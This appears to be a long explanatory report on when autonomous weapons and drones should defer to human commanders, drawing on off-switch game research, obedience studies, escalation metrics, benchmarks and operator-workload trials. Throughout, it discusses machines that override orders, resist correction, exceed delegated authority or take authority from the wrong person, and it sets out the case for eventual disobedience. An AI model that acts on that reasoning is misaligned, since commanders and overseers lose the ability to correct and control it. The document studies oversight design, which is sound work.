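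An informative estimate of risk doesn't mean that intervening will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a test in which a small language model answered 57% of questions correctly when left alone. The researchers then interrupted the model and rolled it back whenever a calibrated risk score passed a threshold. Accuracy fell to 54% at the best of the six thresholds they tried. The test used rollbacks rather than questions to a person, so it doesn't show that asking a human fails. It does support comparing the system's expected loss with the loss expected after a handover, as the deferral rule does, instead of looking at the system's risk alone.

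### Asking before it is too late

A drone approaching a target makes a series of decisions, and some of them can't be reversed. Suppose it puts p at 0.90 for a truck and is about to fly behind a ridge for a closer look. The new image has a 90% chance of raising p to 0.96 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.36. The penalties are the same as in the first example, with a penalty of 1 for asking.

| Plan | Expected loss |
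|---|---|
| Ask now | 6 − 4.5 × 0.90 = 1.95 |
| Look first, with the radio link still working behind the ridge | 0.9 × 1.68 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.87 |
| Look first, with no radio link behind the ridge | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 3.96 |

If the link will survive, the drone should look first, because it can still ask if the image is good and hold fire if it is bad. If the ridge will block the link, looking first doubles the expected loss, because the drone won't be able to ask later. Its uncertainty about the truck is the same in both cases.

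Engineers can treat the decision to ask a human as an "optimal stopping" problem, in which the system decides at every step whether to hand over or continue and collect more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) and *ReDAct* (2026) both study step-by-step deferral by AI agents, though their agents hand over to a stronger model instead of a person. Lin and colleagues explain that irreversible steps favour asking early because each one removes options, so a person who takes over later can save less. On this view, an uncertainty signal has to be early as well as accurate, since even a perfectly calibrated warning is useless after the aircraft has released the bomb.

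A designer also cannot find the reliability of a whole mission by multiplying the system's confidence at each step, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin toss that decides whether each of two steps succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time, so a calibrated system gives each one 0.5, and the product is 0.25. But the true chance of completing the mission is 0.5 if both steps need the same coin to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails. For a drone, one bad map could make the route, the target location and the check for friendly troops fail together.

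Small risks also add up over a long deployment. A drone with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each decision has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it through 1,000 decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learning system that faces such risks and can query a "mentor", and lists autonomous weapons with a human operator as a possible application. The paper first shows that, in general, a system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided every one.

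Their second result, however, is that a system can ask mainly when a situation is unfamiliar, provided that what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Its rate of queries then falls towards zero, and its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to systems that must perform well as well as avoid catastrophe. These results support letting a drone defer less often as it gains experience, and more often again when it moves to a new theatre.

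The assumptions behind the 2024 guarantee, however, fit war poorly. One version holds against an opponent who chooses every situation the system meets, but it excludes even the simple family of rules "act above some cut-off between 0 and 1". The other version allows such rules but assumes that the opponent can only choose a spread-out probability distribution from which situations are drawn, not the exact situations. An enemy who builds a decoy to exploit one flaw in a drone's camera comes close to picking the exact situation.

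Learning can be slow, too. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the total shortfall over T decisions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall per decision falls by slightly less than half over a million decisions. A real system could do much better than this worst case, but a commander couldn't count on it.

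### Doubt about what the commander wants

The examples so far involve doubt about facts, such as whether a truck carries ammunition. A machine can also be unsure what its commander wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this kind of doubt gives a machine a reason to let a person overrule it.

In the game, a robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to produce the best result for the human. Switching off is worth zero, but only the human knows how much the action is worth.

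Suppose a drone has orders to destroy a bridge. Its software estimates an 80% chance that the commander still wants it destroyed, which would make destroying it worth 10, and a 20% chance that the commander now needs the bridge for an advance, which would make destroying it worth −20.

Act at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switch off = 0

Wait for the commander = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best, because the commander will stop the attack only if it would do harm. It beats the next best option by 4, the expected harm that the commander prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot then has a reason to defer even if no one programs obedience as a separate goal.

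Human error weakens the result. If the commander gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the drone does better by acting alone once e is above one third. This threshold falls as the drone becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that the commander wants the bridge destroyed, an error rate of 2% is enough to remove the reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, so giving the toddler an off switch would only make things worse.

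They also derive a formula for a more realistic person, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait, Δ, is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's real value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgment. The second is what the robot would lose if the human's interventions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

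Calibration also matters when a weapon must either act or wait for a human, because the best level of uncertainty is the accurate one. A designer could make the weapon always wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result does not always hold. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that it assumes a single round of play, a rational human and no loss from asking for feedback, and that small changes to any of these can produce a machine that resists correction. The bridge example depends on the third assumption. If tanks are about to cross and waiting would lower the payoff by more than 4, the drone should attack without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that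 a machine might not value learning what people want, or might not expect to learn it correctly from their responses.

The original game also assumes that the human has all the machine's information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that deletes files and can detect whether the code is old or new. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the older or the newer of two operating systems. New code crashes the older system, while old code doesn't work on the newer one. If the assistant always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code immediately and waits for approval only with new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. A perfectly rational human is therefore better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

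A drone and its commander often each have information the other lacks. The drone may see farm workers beside a truck, while the commander knows about a ceasefire that starts at noon. Garber and colleagues prove that in such cases, giving the human more information, or adding a limited communication channel, can make the best strategy involve less deferral. The joint result never gets worse, so a buyer who measured only the deferral rate could mistake an improvement for a loss of control.

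### Should a machine ever disobey?

The machine in the off-switch game chooses whether to consult a human, while the one in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) already has an order and must decide whether to follow it. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, so a robot that learns those aims from a series of orders and then pursues them can do better on average than one that follows every order literally. In the paper's model, blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes.

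The proof gives only limited support for disobedient weapons, because it assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what people might care about. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the things that mattered to the human. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model instead included irrelevant things, the robot erred towards obedience and still did better than the blindly obedient robot.

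A weapon would be prone to the first kind of error. Suppose a drone's software cannot represent friendly troops, and its commander keeps ordering it to ignore enemy trucks on the west bank, where those troops are operating. Because the software cannot take the troops into account, it classifies each order as a mistake and assigns a higher and higher probability to attacking being the right choice.

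As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey every order for an initial period, such as ten orders, while its software checks how well its model explains them. If the model often implies that the human's first order was wrong, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

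For weapons, the harm from challenging an order also depends on what the order is. A drone that questions an order to attack loses time, but one that overrides an order to hold fire may kill people whom its commander knew about and the drone had no information about. Even someone who accepts the long-term case for disobedience could let a drone query an order to attack and still forbid it to override an order to hold fire.

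### Can anyone put a price on a life?

Many people would object to the worked example from its first line. It gives a wrongful engagement a penalty of 100, ten times the penalty for missing a truck. A wrongful engagement may kill a family, and giving it a number like this seems to treat their lives as something an army can buy.

The usual reply is that a threshold implies a price, just as the weight in a scoring formula does, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a commander lets a drone attack when p is at least t, with no option to ask. At exactly t, attacking and holding fire must be equally good, so

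(cost of a wrongful engagement) × (1 − t) = (cost of a missed engagement) × t

Setting the threshold at t therefore means treating a wrongful engagement as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed one. That ratio is 9 at a threshold of 90%, 99 at 99%, and 999 at 99.9%. An officer who demands "near certainty" has also chosen a ratio, but nobody can check or dispute it because it is unstated.

The algebra doesn't show how much weight to give a wrongful attack, or that the weight should be the same for every target. Using a single threshold for a lone driver and a crowded bus would imply that wrongly attacking either is equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

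A more technical version of the objection is that no finite ratio is acceptable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that some aims should have "lexical priority", the kind of strict ranking under which a drone that never left its hangar won the earlier trial. Giving this priority to avoiding wrongful engagements would require a t of 100%. No sensor provides complete certainty, so the drone would never fire, and the ranking gives no guidance on when it should ask.

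Benavoli and colleagues apply lexical priority to a shutdown instruction, which a machine can observe, so that obeying it comes before every other task, however valuable the task seems. Designers could combine the two approaches in a weapon. They would use finite penalties to decide what it should do when it is unsure about a target, while an order to stop would override any calculation.

They also argue that people sometimes find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A commander choosing between such options may answer differently on different days. Software that assumes there is always a best answer will treat this inconsistency as human error, and the off-switch game shows that a machine has less reason to defer to a person who makes errors. A designer who averaged the commander's answers would get a precise trade-off that the commander never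 accepted. The interface could let the commander answer "I can't rank these", and the software could respond by leaving such decisions to a person.

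## How can recognising the limits of authority be measured?

A drone can assign a 99.9% probability that a vehicle on the west bank is an enemy truck and still have no permission to attack it. The deferral formula, which compares the expected losses of acting and asking, would favour firing, and a better camera would only raise that probability. Testers therefore need different scenarios and a different calculation to measure whether a system recognises the limits of its authority.

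### Permission and confidence

The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* defines authority as "the delegated power to make decisions and use resources". That power doesn't depend on how likely its holder is to decide correctly.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies a confidence threshold, like the one in Chow's reject option, to AI agents, and counts a decision as right if it matches what the person would prefer. A weapon built this way would ask its commander for approval less often as its predictions improved, and never if they were perfect. But correctly predicting that the commander would approve doesn't give the weapon permission to act. A lieutenant who is certain the general would approve a strike still needs approval if the general has reserved the decision.

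*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses this distinction to test AI agents doing office work. In each of 156 short scenarios, an agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. "Which of the two files do you mean?" is a request for a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" is a request for permission, even if the agent knows everything about the file. The drone's equivalents are "Is that truck carrying ammunition?" and "May I attack on the west bank?" A sharper image might answer the first question, but only someone with authority over the west bank can answer the second.

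### What orders limit

Orders can limit a system's authority in at least six ways.

| Limit | How an order might express it | What could make it hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Military trucks only | The enemy has hired farm trucks |
| Place | East bank only | Jamming has blurred the drone's position |
| Time | Until dawn | The commander has ended the patrol early |
| Weapon | Small missiles, no bombs | Little, if the software knows what it carries |
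| Expected civilian harm | No attack if bystanders are likely to be hurt | People are inside a building |
| Level of command | Brigade must approve attacks near the village | The person replying may not be at brigade |

Each limit must be given to the software in a form it can check. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a project of the US Naval Postgraduate School and Raytheon, expresses naval orders in a structured language that people and machines can both read. The orders include rules of engagement as preset authorities, time-outs that end a delegation, safe zones, and periods when a permission applies. Software checks the orders for contradictions before launch. Each phase of a mission ends in success, failure or "exception", and an exception can make the vehicle wait for instructions.

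*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) instead gives a language model rules in ordinary English for guarding a checkpoint. One rule forbids pursuing people beyond the perimeter without authorisation, and another restricts the system to observing and reporting if it suspects civilians are present. An officer can easily read these rules, but a phrase like "hostile intent" is much more open to interpretation than a map coordinate.

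Requiring permission can also catch mistakes about targets. In one of the naval scenarios, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radar signals. In one version, a robot swarm goes straight from detection to action and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, a human must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, and the attack doesn't happen. Brutzman and colleagues designed the scenario to make this point, and it assumes that the human sees through the deception, so it can't show how often the safeguard would work.

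*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the set of actions an organisation has authorised in advance a "delegation envelope". Because a system may be unsure whether an action lies inside the envelope, Armesto and Kolb let the system act alone only if the probability that every condition holds reaches a threshold, which is higher for more severe actions. If jamming leaves the drone 90% sure that a truck is on the east bank, that may be enough for it to photograph the truck but not to destroy it.

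They also point out that an organisation may forbid a sequence of actions even though it permits each one. If an order allows attacks that would damage at most one civilian house, ten attacks could damage ten houses while each complied with the order. The drone would still get full marks on a test that scored each attack separately.

### Four measures and their denominators

Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, propose four measures of whether an agent asks at the right times. They have not tried the measures on a system, and two of the definitions leave the denominator unclear.

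| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation precision | Escalations in which human review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was required | All escalations |
| Escalation recall | Cases requiring escalation in which the system escalated before acting | All cases requiring escalation |
| False-autonomy rate | Unauthorised actions carried out without escalation | Unclear: all cases outside authority, or all decisions made without asking |
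| Over-escalation rate | Cases escalated although they were inside the system's authority | Unclear: all cases inside authority, all cases, or all escalations |

Suppose a drone makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of which lie outside its authority. It escalates 95 of those 100 and attacks in the other five cases. It also escalates 95 decisions that it had the authority to make itself.

Escalation recall = 95 ÷ 100 = 95%

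Escalation precision = 95 ÷ 190 = 50%

The false-autonomy rate is 5% if testers divide the five attacks by the 100 cases outside the drone's authority, but only 0.6% if they divide by the 810 decisions it made without asking. The over-escalation rate is 10.6% if they divide the 95 unnecessary requests by the 900 cases within its authority, 9.5% if they divide by all 1,000 cases, and 50% if they divide by the 190 requests it made. A manufacturer could report the most flattering figure for each rate without lying.

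False autonomy is best measured as a share of the 100 cases outside the drone's authority, and over-escalation as a share of the 900 inside it, because neither rate then depends on how common each kind of case is. Precision, by contrast, changes with the mix of cases. If only 100 of 10,000 decisions were outside its authority, a drone that behaved the same way would escalate 95 of those and 1,045 of the others, so its precision would fall from 50% to 8%.

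False autonomy and recall add up to 100% only if the drone attacks whenever it fails to ask. If it had held fire in three of the five cases, recall would still be 95% but false autonomy would be 2%. Directive 3000.09 allows the drone to break off an attack instead of asking, so false autonomy is the better measure of whether the drone complies.

Under this definition of precision, an escalation also counts as correct if the human changed the outcome, even when the system had authority to decide alone. Air University's *Mission Command* describes senior commanders who watch live data feeds and feel compelled to step in when a subordinate's initiative departs slightly from what they expected. If such a commander overruled the drone in 19 of its 95 needless escalations, precision would rise to 60%. Testers can avoid this by counting an escalation as correct only if the orders required it.

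The table compares the same drone with one that escalates everything and one that rarely asks. The last column is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) calls "Ask-F1" and uses for AI agents that need missing information. This measure stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything.

| Drone | Recall | Precision | False autonomy | Over-escalation | Ask-F1 |
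|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates 190, of which 95 needed it | 95% | 50% | 5% | 10.6% | 0.66 |
| Escalates all 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Escalates 60, of which 55 needed it | 55% | 92% | 45% | 0.6% | 0.69 |

Ask-F1 penalises the drone that asks about everything, but it ranks the third drone highest, even though that drone exceeds its authority nine times as often as the first drone. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may suit office software, where a needless question and a wrong guess both waste time. For a weapon, it makes more sense to set a maximum false-autonomy rate and then compare over-escalation among the drones that meet it.

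Five failures in 100 cases are consistent with a true false-autonomy rate from about 2% to 11%. Cases outside a system's authority may be rare on ordinary patrols, so testers will have to stage most of them.

### What should count as a correct escalation?

A query does little good if it goes to someone who can't grant permission. Suppose 20 of the first drone's 95 necessary escalations went to an operator when the orders reserved the decision for brigade headquarters. If we count only the escalations that reached the right level, recall is 75%.

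The wording of the query matters too. When agents in Pochampally's study stopped to ask, the researchers replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents then took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing. If a drone asks "Attack now, or wait for the convoy to pass?", a yes doesn't tell it which to do.

High agreement with human judges doesn't prove that a system has recognised the limits of its authority. After seeing the test, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that chose its response by looking for certain words. It agreed with the judges more often than eight of the ten AI models did. But the test included 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user had requested the action. The rule's decision changed in only nine of those pairs. A tester could check the drone in the same way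 by moving one truck across the river and changing nothing else.

The test should also require the drone to act, because a questionnaire about when to ask is evidently a poor substitute for a trial. All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out a task with software tools than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

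### Initiative or insubordination?

To use any of these measures, someone must decide which cases lay outside the system's authority. They can do this with a map when the limit is a river, but it is much harder when the order states a purpose and leaves the method open.

Many Western armies deliberately let subordinates decide how to carry out their orders. This approach, called **mission command**, grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice. The commander sets out the intent, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides the rest. A subordinate who refers every decision upward is therefore failing at the job. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the mission command principles of NATO, Australia, the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Canada. Australian doctrine describes a "duty to exercise initiative", while the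 British list has "freedom of action" instead.

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines, which would act alone within a commander's intent. They argue that continuous human control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it fails when an enemy jams the link. But they also reproduce a 2020 assessment of which principles can apply to machines. According to that assessment, competence and accepting risk can apply, mutual trust cannot, and the answer for both commander's intent and initiative is "yes and no". They acknowledge that a complex environment makes a machine more likely to misread its orders and go beyond them.

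Richard and colleagues use a scenario called "Initiative or insubordination" to show how hard this would be to detect. Software coordinates a campaign across strategic, operational and tactical headquarters, and reorders priorities as the situation changes without being asked. It might be responding to new intelligence, as its commander wants, or it might have misread the commander's intent. Both can produce the same new priorities. Each change also gives lower headquarters new tasks, so a misreading at the top can spread before anyone notices it.

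An observer who sees only the list can't tell the two apart. A tester with a recording of the run can replay it many times without the new intelligence, which is close to something the study suggests. If the software usually makes the same change, the intelligence wasn't the reason.

People disagree about vague instructions as well. Pochampally's three judges, all computer-science students, agreed only moderately on when an agent should act. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the share of votes for acting fell only from 81% when the user requested the action to 53% when the user asked for something narrower. Most judges still approved the unrequested action in eight of the 12 pairs, whereas the models treated the missing request as close to a prohibition. Three students' views don't show what brigade commanders think, but officers could well split in the same way over a drone that destroys a second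 bridge to serve the purpose of an order about the first.

Testers could ask the commander who wrote the order to rule on each case before the trial, and report separately the cases that other officers dispute. They can also test how consistently a system interprets an order without settling which interpretation is right. Armesto and Kolb propose rewording the order and comparing the actions that the system classifies as authorised each time. Suppose it classifies 80 actions as authorised under one wording and 70 under another, with 60 in common. Of the 90 different actions, 30 are then authorised under only one wording.

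Stability = 1 − 30 ÷ 90 = 67%

Low stability is a warning, but high stability is only mildly reassuring, since a system can misread every version in the same way.

Clearer orders would remove part of the problem. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they decided correctly whether to act or ask at least 97% of the time. Brutzman and colleagues say that if a commander can't fully review and understand a machine's orders, the orders are probably badly defined. But mission command deliberately leaves room for judgment, because no plan foresees everything.

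One compromise is to state the purpose loosely and the limits strictly. The drone could choose its own route, timing and order of targets to achieve the commander's intent, but it could never cross the river, even if crossing would serve that intent. A tester can check that rule. The compromise would give up some of what armies value in mission command, because a good officer cut off from headquarters may sometimes be right to cross.

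### Conflicting, expired and unlawful orders

So far, passing the decision to a person with authority has counted as success. That measure works badly when two people have authority, when the person's authority has lapsed, or when the person orders a crime.

Conflicts of authority are likely in coalitions. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, allied countries connect their decision-support software to a shared system, but each keeps its own rules of engagement and chain of command. Suppose one country permits attacks within 200 metres of a village and another forbids them. The stricter country's drone shouldn't attack just because the nearest officer, who is from the other country, approves. Armesto and Kolb call it "misdelegation" when a system takes its authority from the wrong person.

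*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a strict solution for chosen classes of attack. Each designated officer controls a separate digital lock, and the weapon can use force only if all the officers allow it. One compromised component can't authorise an attack on its own, but one officer who is asleep or out of contact can block an attack that everyone else wants. A trial of such a system would therefore have to count missed engagements too.

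A system can follow an order that expires at a fixed time by checking a clock. Cancelling an order early is harder because the cancellation has to reach every part of the system that relies on the order. Richard and colleagues warn that AI agents can hold old and updated information side by side without being able to tell which is authoritative. A planning program might record at 02:00 that the commander has withdrawn permission to attack, while a program it directs still holds the earlier order and sends a drone at 02:10. Testers could withdraw permission mid-mission and record how long the last part of the system takes to comply and how many attacks the system launches in the meantime. Commanders can limit how long a withdrawn order stays in effect by granting authority for 30 minutes at a time, but the mission is then interrupted whenever jamming prevents a renewal.

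Deference to the nearest human is plainly the wrong criterion when an order is unlawful. International law requires soldiers to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A drone's designers can decide whether an operator's approval is enough to release a weapon. Under the checkpoint rules for the language model, approval is not enough, because an operator's instructions cannot override the rules of engagement. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that "harmful policy can still authorize harmful action", so this helps only if the rules themselves are lawful.

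Escalation recall can miss this failure completely. Suppose ten of the drone's 95 correct escalations concerned a marked ambulance, and the operator ordered an attack each time. If the drone obeyed, its recall would still be 95%. In these cases, the drone should refuse and report the order to someone other than the operator. Scores should depend on what the drone does after it gets an answer.

A drone would need a short, specific list of orders to refuse, since software that judged legality broadly would also refuse lawful attacks, and an enemy could learn to trigger its refusals. Testers can check for wrongful refusals by including lawful orders that look suspicious, such as an attack on a military truck parked beside an ambulance when the expected harm is within the rules. They should also include forged approvals. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures on orders so that a vehicle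 can verify who sent them, but a signature does not make an unlawful order lawful.

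## What does frequent deferral cost in combat?

A drone that correctly refers a decision to the right operator still has to wait for the answer. The wait depends largely on how many other machines are sending requests to the same operator. Meanwhile the drone uses up its battery, it may lose its radio link or be shot down, and its target may leave. As requests increase, these losses rise slowly while the operator has time to spare and very quickly once the operator is nearly fully occupied.

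### A queue with one operator

Suppose one operator answers requests from 20 drones. Together the drones face four decisions a minute, and the operator spends an average of 30 seconds on each request, so can answer two a minute. If the drones defer a share *d* of their decisions, the operator receives 4*d* requests a minute.

The simplest standard model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another. Answering times also vary at random around their average (they follow an exponential distribution). The operator takes requests in order, never rests and never drops one. In the long run,

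Average wait, including the decision = 1 ÷ (2 − 4d) minutes

Share of answers that take longer than t minutes = e^(−(2 − 4d) × t)

The last column below applies the second formula to a target that stays visible for two minutes.

| Deferral rate | Requests a minute | Time the operator is busy | Average wait | Answers that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 20% | 38 seconds | 4% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute | 14% |
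| 40% | 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 45% |
| 45% | 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 67% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in time |

Raising the deferral rate from 25% to 45% less than doubles the number of requests but makes the average wait five times as long. Random requests tend to come in bunches, and an operator who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to clear the backlog.

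Deferring more often can reduce the number of decisions a human makes in time. When the drones defer 25% of their decisions, the operator gives about 52 timely answers an hour. This peaks at about 59 when they defer a third, then falls to 36 when they defer 45%, because at that rate the operator spends most of the hour on targets that have already gone.

Each request also delays the ones behind it. At 25%, one extra request adds about a minute to the other drones' total waiting time. At 45%, it adds about 45 minutes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this delay in the penalty for asking, so its software requires a stronger reason to defer as the backlog grows. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential when they were slower. For a drone that weighs expected losses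 before asking, a long queue is one thing that can raise the penalty for asking from 1 to 8.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait at a 45% deferral rate would be 2.75 minutes instead of five. A battle may also end before long-run averages apply. At a 60% deferral rate, the backlog grows by about 0.4 requests a minute, so after half an hour it would be large but finite, at around 12 requests. The model also doesn't account for operators tiring or hurrying.

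### How many machines can one person supervise?

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how people cope as they are given more decisions to make. Canada's defence department partly funded the work. In two-minute rounds of 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts, members of the public watched a simulated radar screen and used a written decision tree to label each contact hostile or non-hostile. The results cover the 18 of 28 participants who completed enough of the task.

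A person needed about 12 seconds per contact, so they could label roughly ten in a round. The software then labelled the rest at random. In a simple model that roughly matched the results, someone who correctly follows the tree calls 4.6% of harmless contacts hostile. With 15 contacts on the screen, the figure rises to about 20%. Most of that increase comes from the random labels, which the researchers chose for convenience. If the software had labelled the remaining contacts harmless instead, there would have been very few false alarms, but about 42% of the hostile contacts would have been missed. An overloaded operator's error rate therefore depends partly on how the system handles the contacts the operator doesn't reach.

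*FleetScape* (2026) describes a test of supervising drones, which is a different task from classifying targets. Six expert pilots used a three-dimensional map in a headset to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each pilot flew seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The experimenters paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what the drones were doing.

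| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload reported by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Larger fleets got more done, but their pilots knew less about them. Awareness fell mostly between 5 and 10 drones, while output per drone fell mostly between 10 and 15. The site had only 532 inspection points, so the 15 drones may have slowed partly because little was left to inspect. Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, but their comments help explain the results. Several said that with 15 drones they stopped trying to direct individual aircraft and left them to the autopilot. If an armed force gave one operator more drones, human direction might likewise decrease even though the written rules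 stayed the same.

Sudden changes in the number of drones also affect how well operators perform. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, a British study, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. They had to name the colour of the one drone that vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it and removing eight or more raised it. After a small decrease, people still reported a higher workload than if the number had been low all along. A commander who hands an operator another unit's drones mid-fight would create the kind of jump that lowered accuracy. However, the task was only to notice a missing drone, which software can usually do by itself.

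The largest field trial gives a more hopeful result. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) followed two commanders who took turns running a swarm at a DARPA exercise. On the main days the swarm included 81 to 93 real air and ground vehicles, plus simulated ones. Sensors recorded signals such as heart rate and speech, and software used them to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) were in the overload range. More than half of those came on two days, and the longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was struggling with a faulty radio network. The sensors did not measure visual workload, so the researchers filled in average values from a model, which could hide some peaks.

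One person could run a swarm of about 100 vehicles, far more than the five that many professional pilots in the inspection study considered realistic, because few decisions came back to the commander. The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as telling them to watch a building, and blocked vehicles tried to find their own way round. None of the decisions that did come back required deciding whether a person was a lawful target. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an operator would be busy 83% of the time with 100 vehicles that each need one answer an hour, or with five vehicles that each need one every three minutes.

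A ratio of machines to operators is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each machine sends requests to its operator. At present there are often more people than machines. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. The US Air Force said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, but it keeps the number classified. Published figures for operator workload in Chinese trials are hard to find.

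### Radio links, exposure and lost targets

Deferral needs a working link in both directions, so that the request reaches the operator and the answer reaches the drone. Suppose jamming blocks a fifth of the requests in the queue example at a deferral rate of 25%. The queue gets shorter, and only 9% of the requests that arrive get a late answer. But only 73% of all requests, including the blocked ones, get an answer in time, down from 86% without jamming. Adding another operator would not help the drones whose requests are blocked.

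Transmitting can also give away a position, and a drone that circles while it waits gives the enemy more time to find it. If a circling drone has a 2% chance of being shot down in any minute, 2% of the drones that wait one minute will be lost, and about 10% of those that wait five. Five minutes is also a quarter of the flight for an aircraft with 20 minutes of battery. The expected loss from deferral is greater for a large crewed aircraft than for a cheap drone, and greater over the front line than over friendly ground.

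Many late answers do no harm, such as when the system holds fire while it waits and the vehicle turns out to be a family car. But if three in ten requests concern valid targets, the drones would lose about two valid targets an hour to late answers at a deferral rate of 25%, and about 22 an hour at 45%. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm deferral does should count these missed engagements separately from the harmless delays.

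### Ships, jammed drones and planned strikes

In **ship defence**, waiting for a person to approve fire at each missile can be fatal. Suppose a ship detects two missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, which will hit in 50 seconds. An operator who takes 30 seconds over each decision would approve firing at the first with 20 seconds left, and at the second ten seconds after impact. The crew therefore makes its main decision earlier, when it switches a gun such as the Phalanx to automatic. Threats are also unusually easy to identify, since very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. An airliner or a friendly aircraft nearby would still be a reason to keep a person watching, ready to stop the gun.

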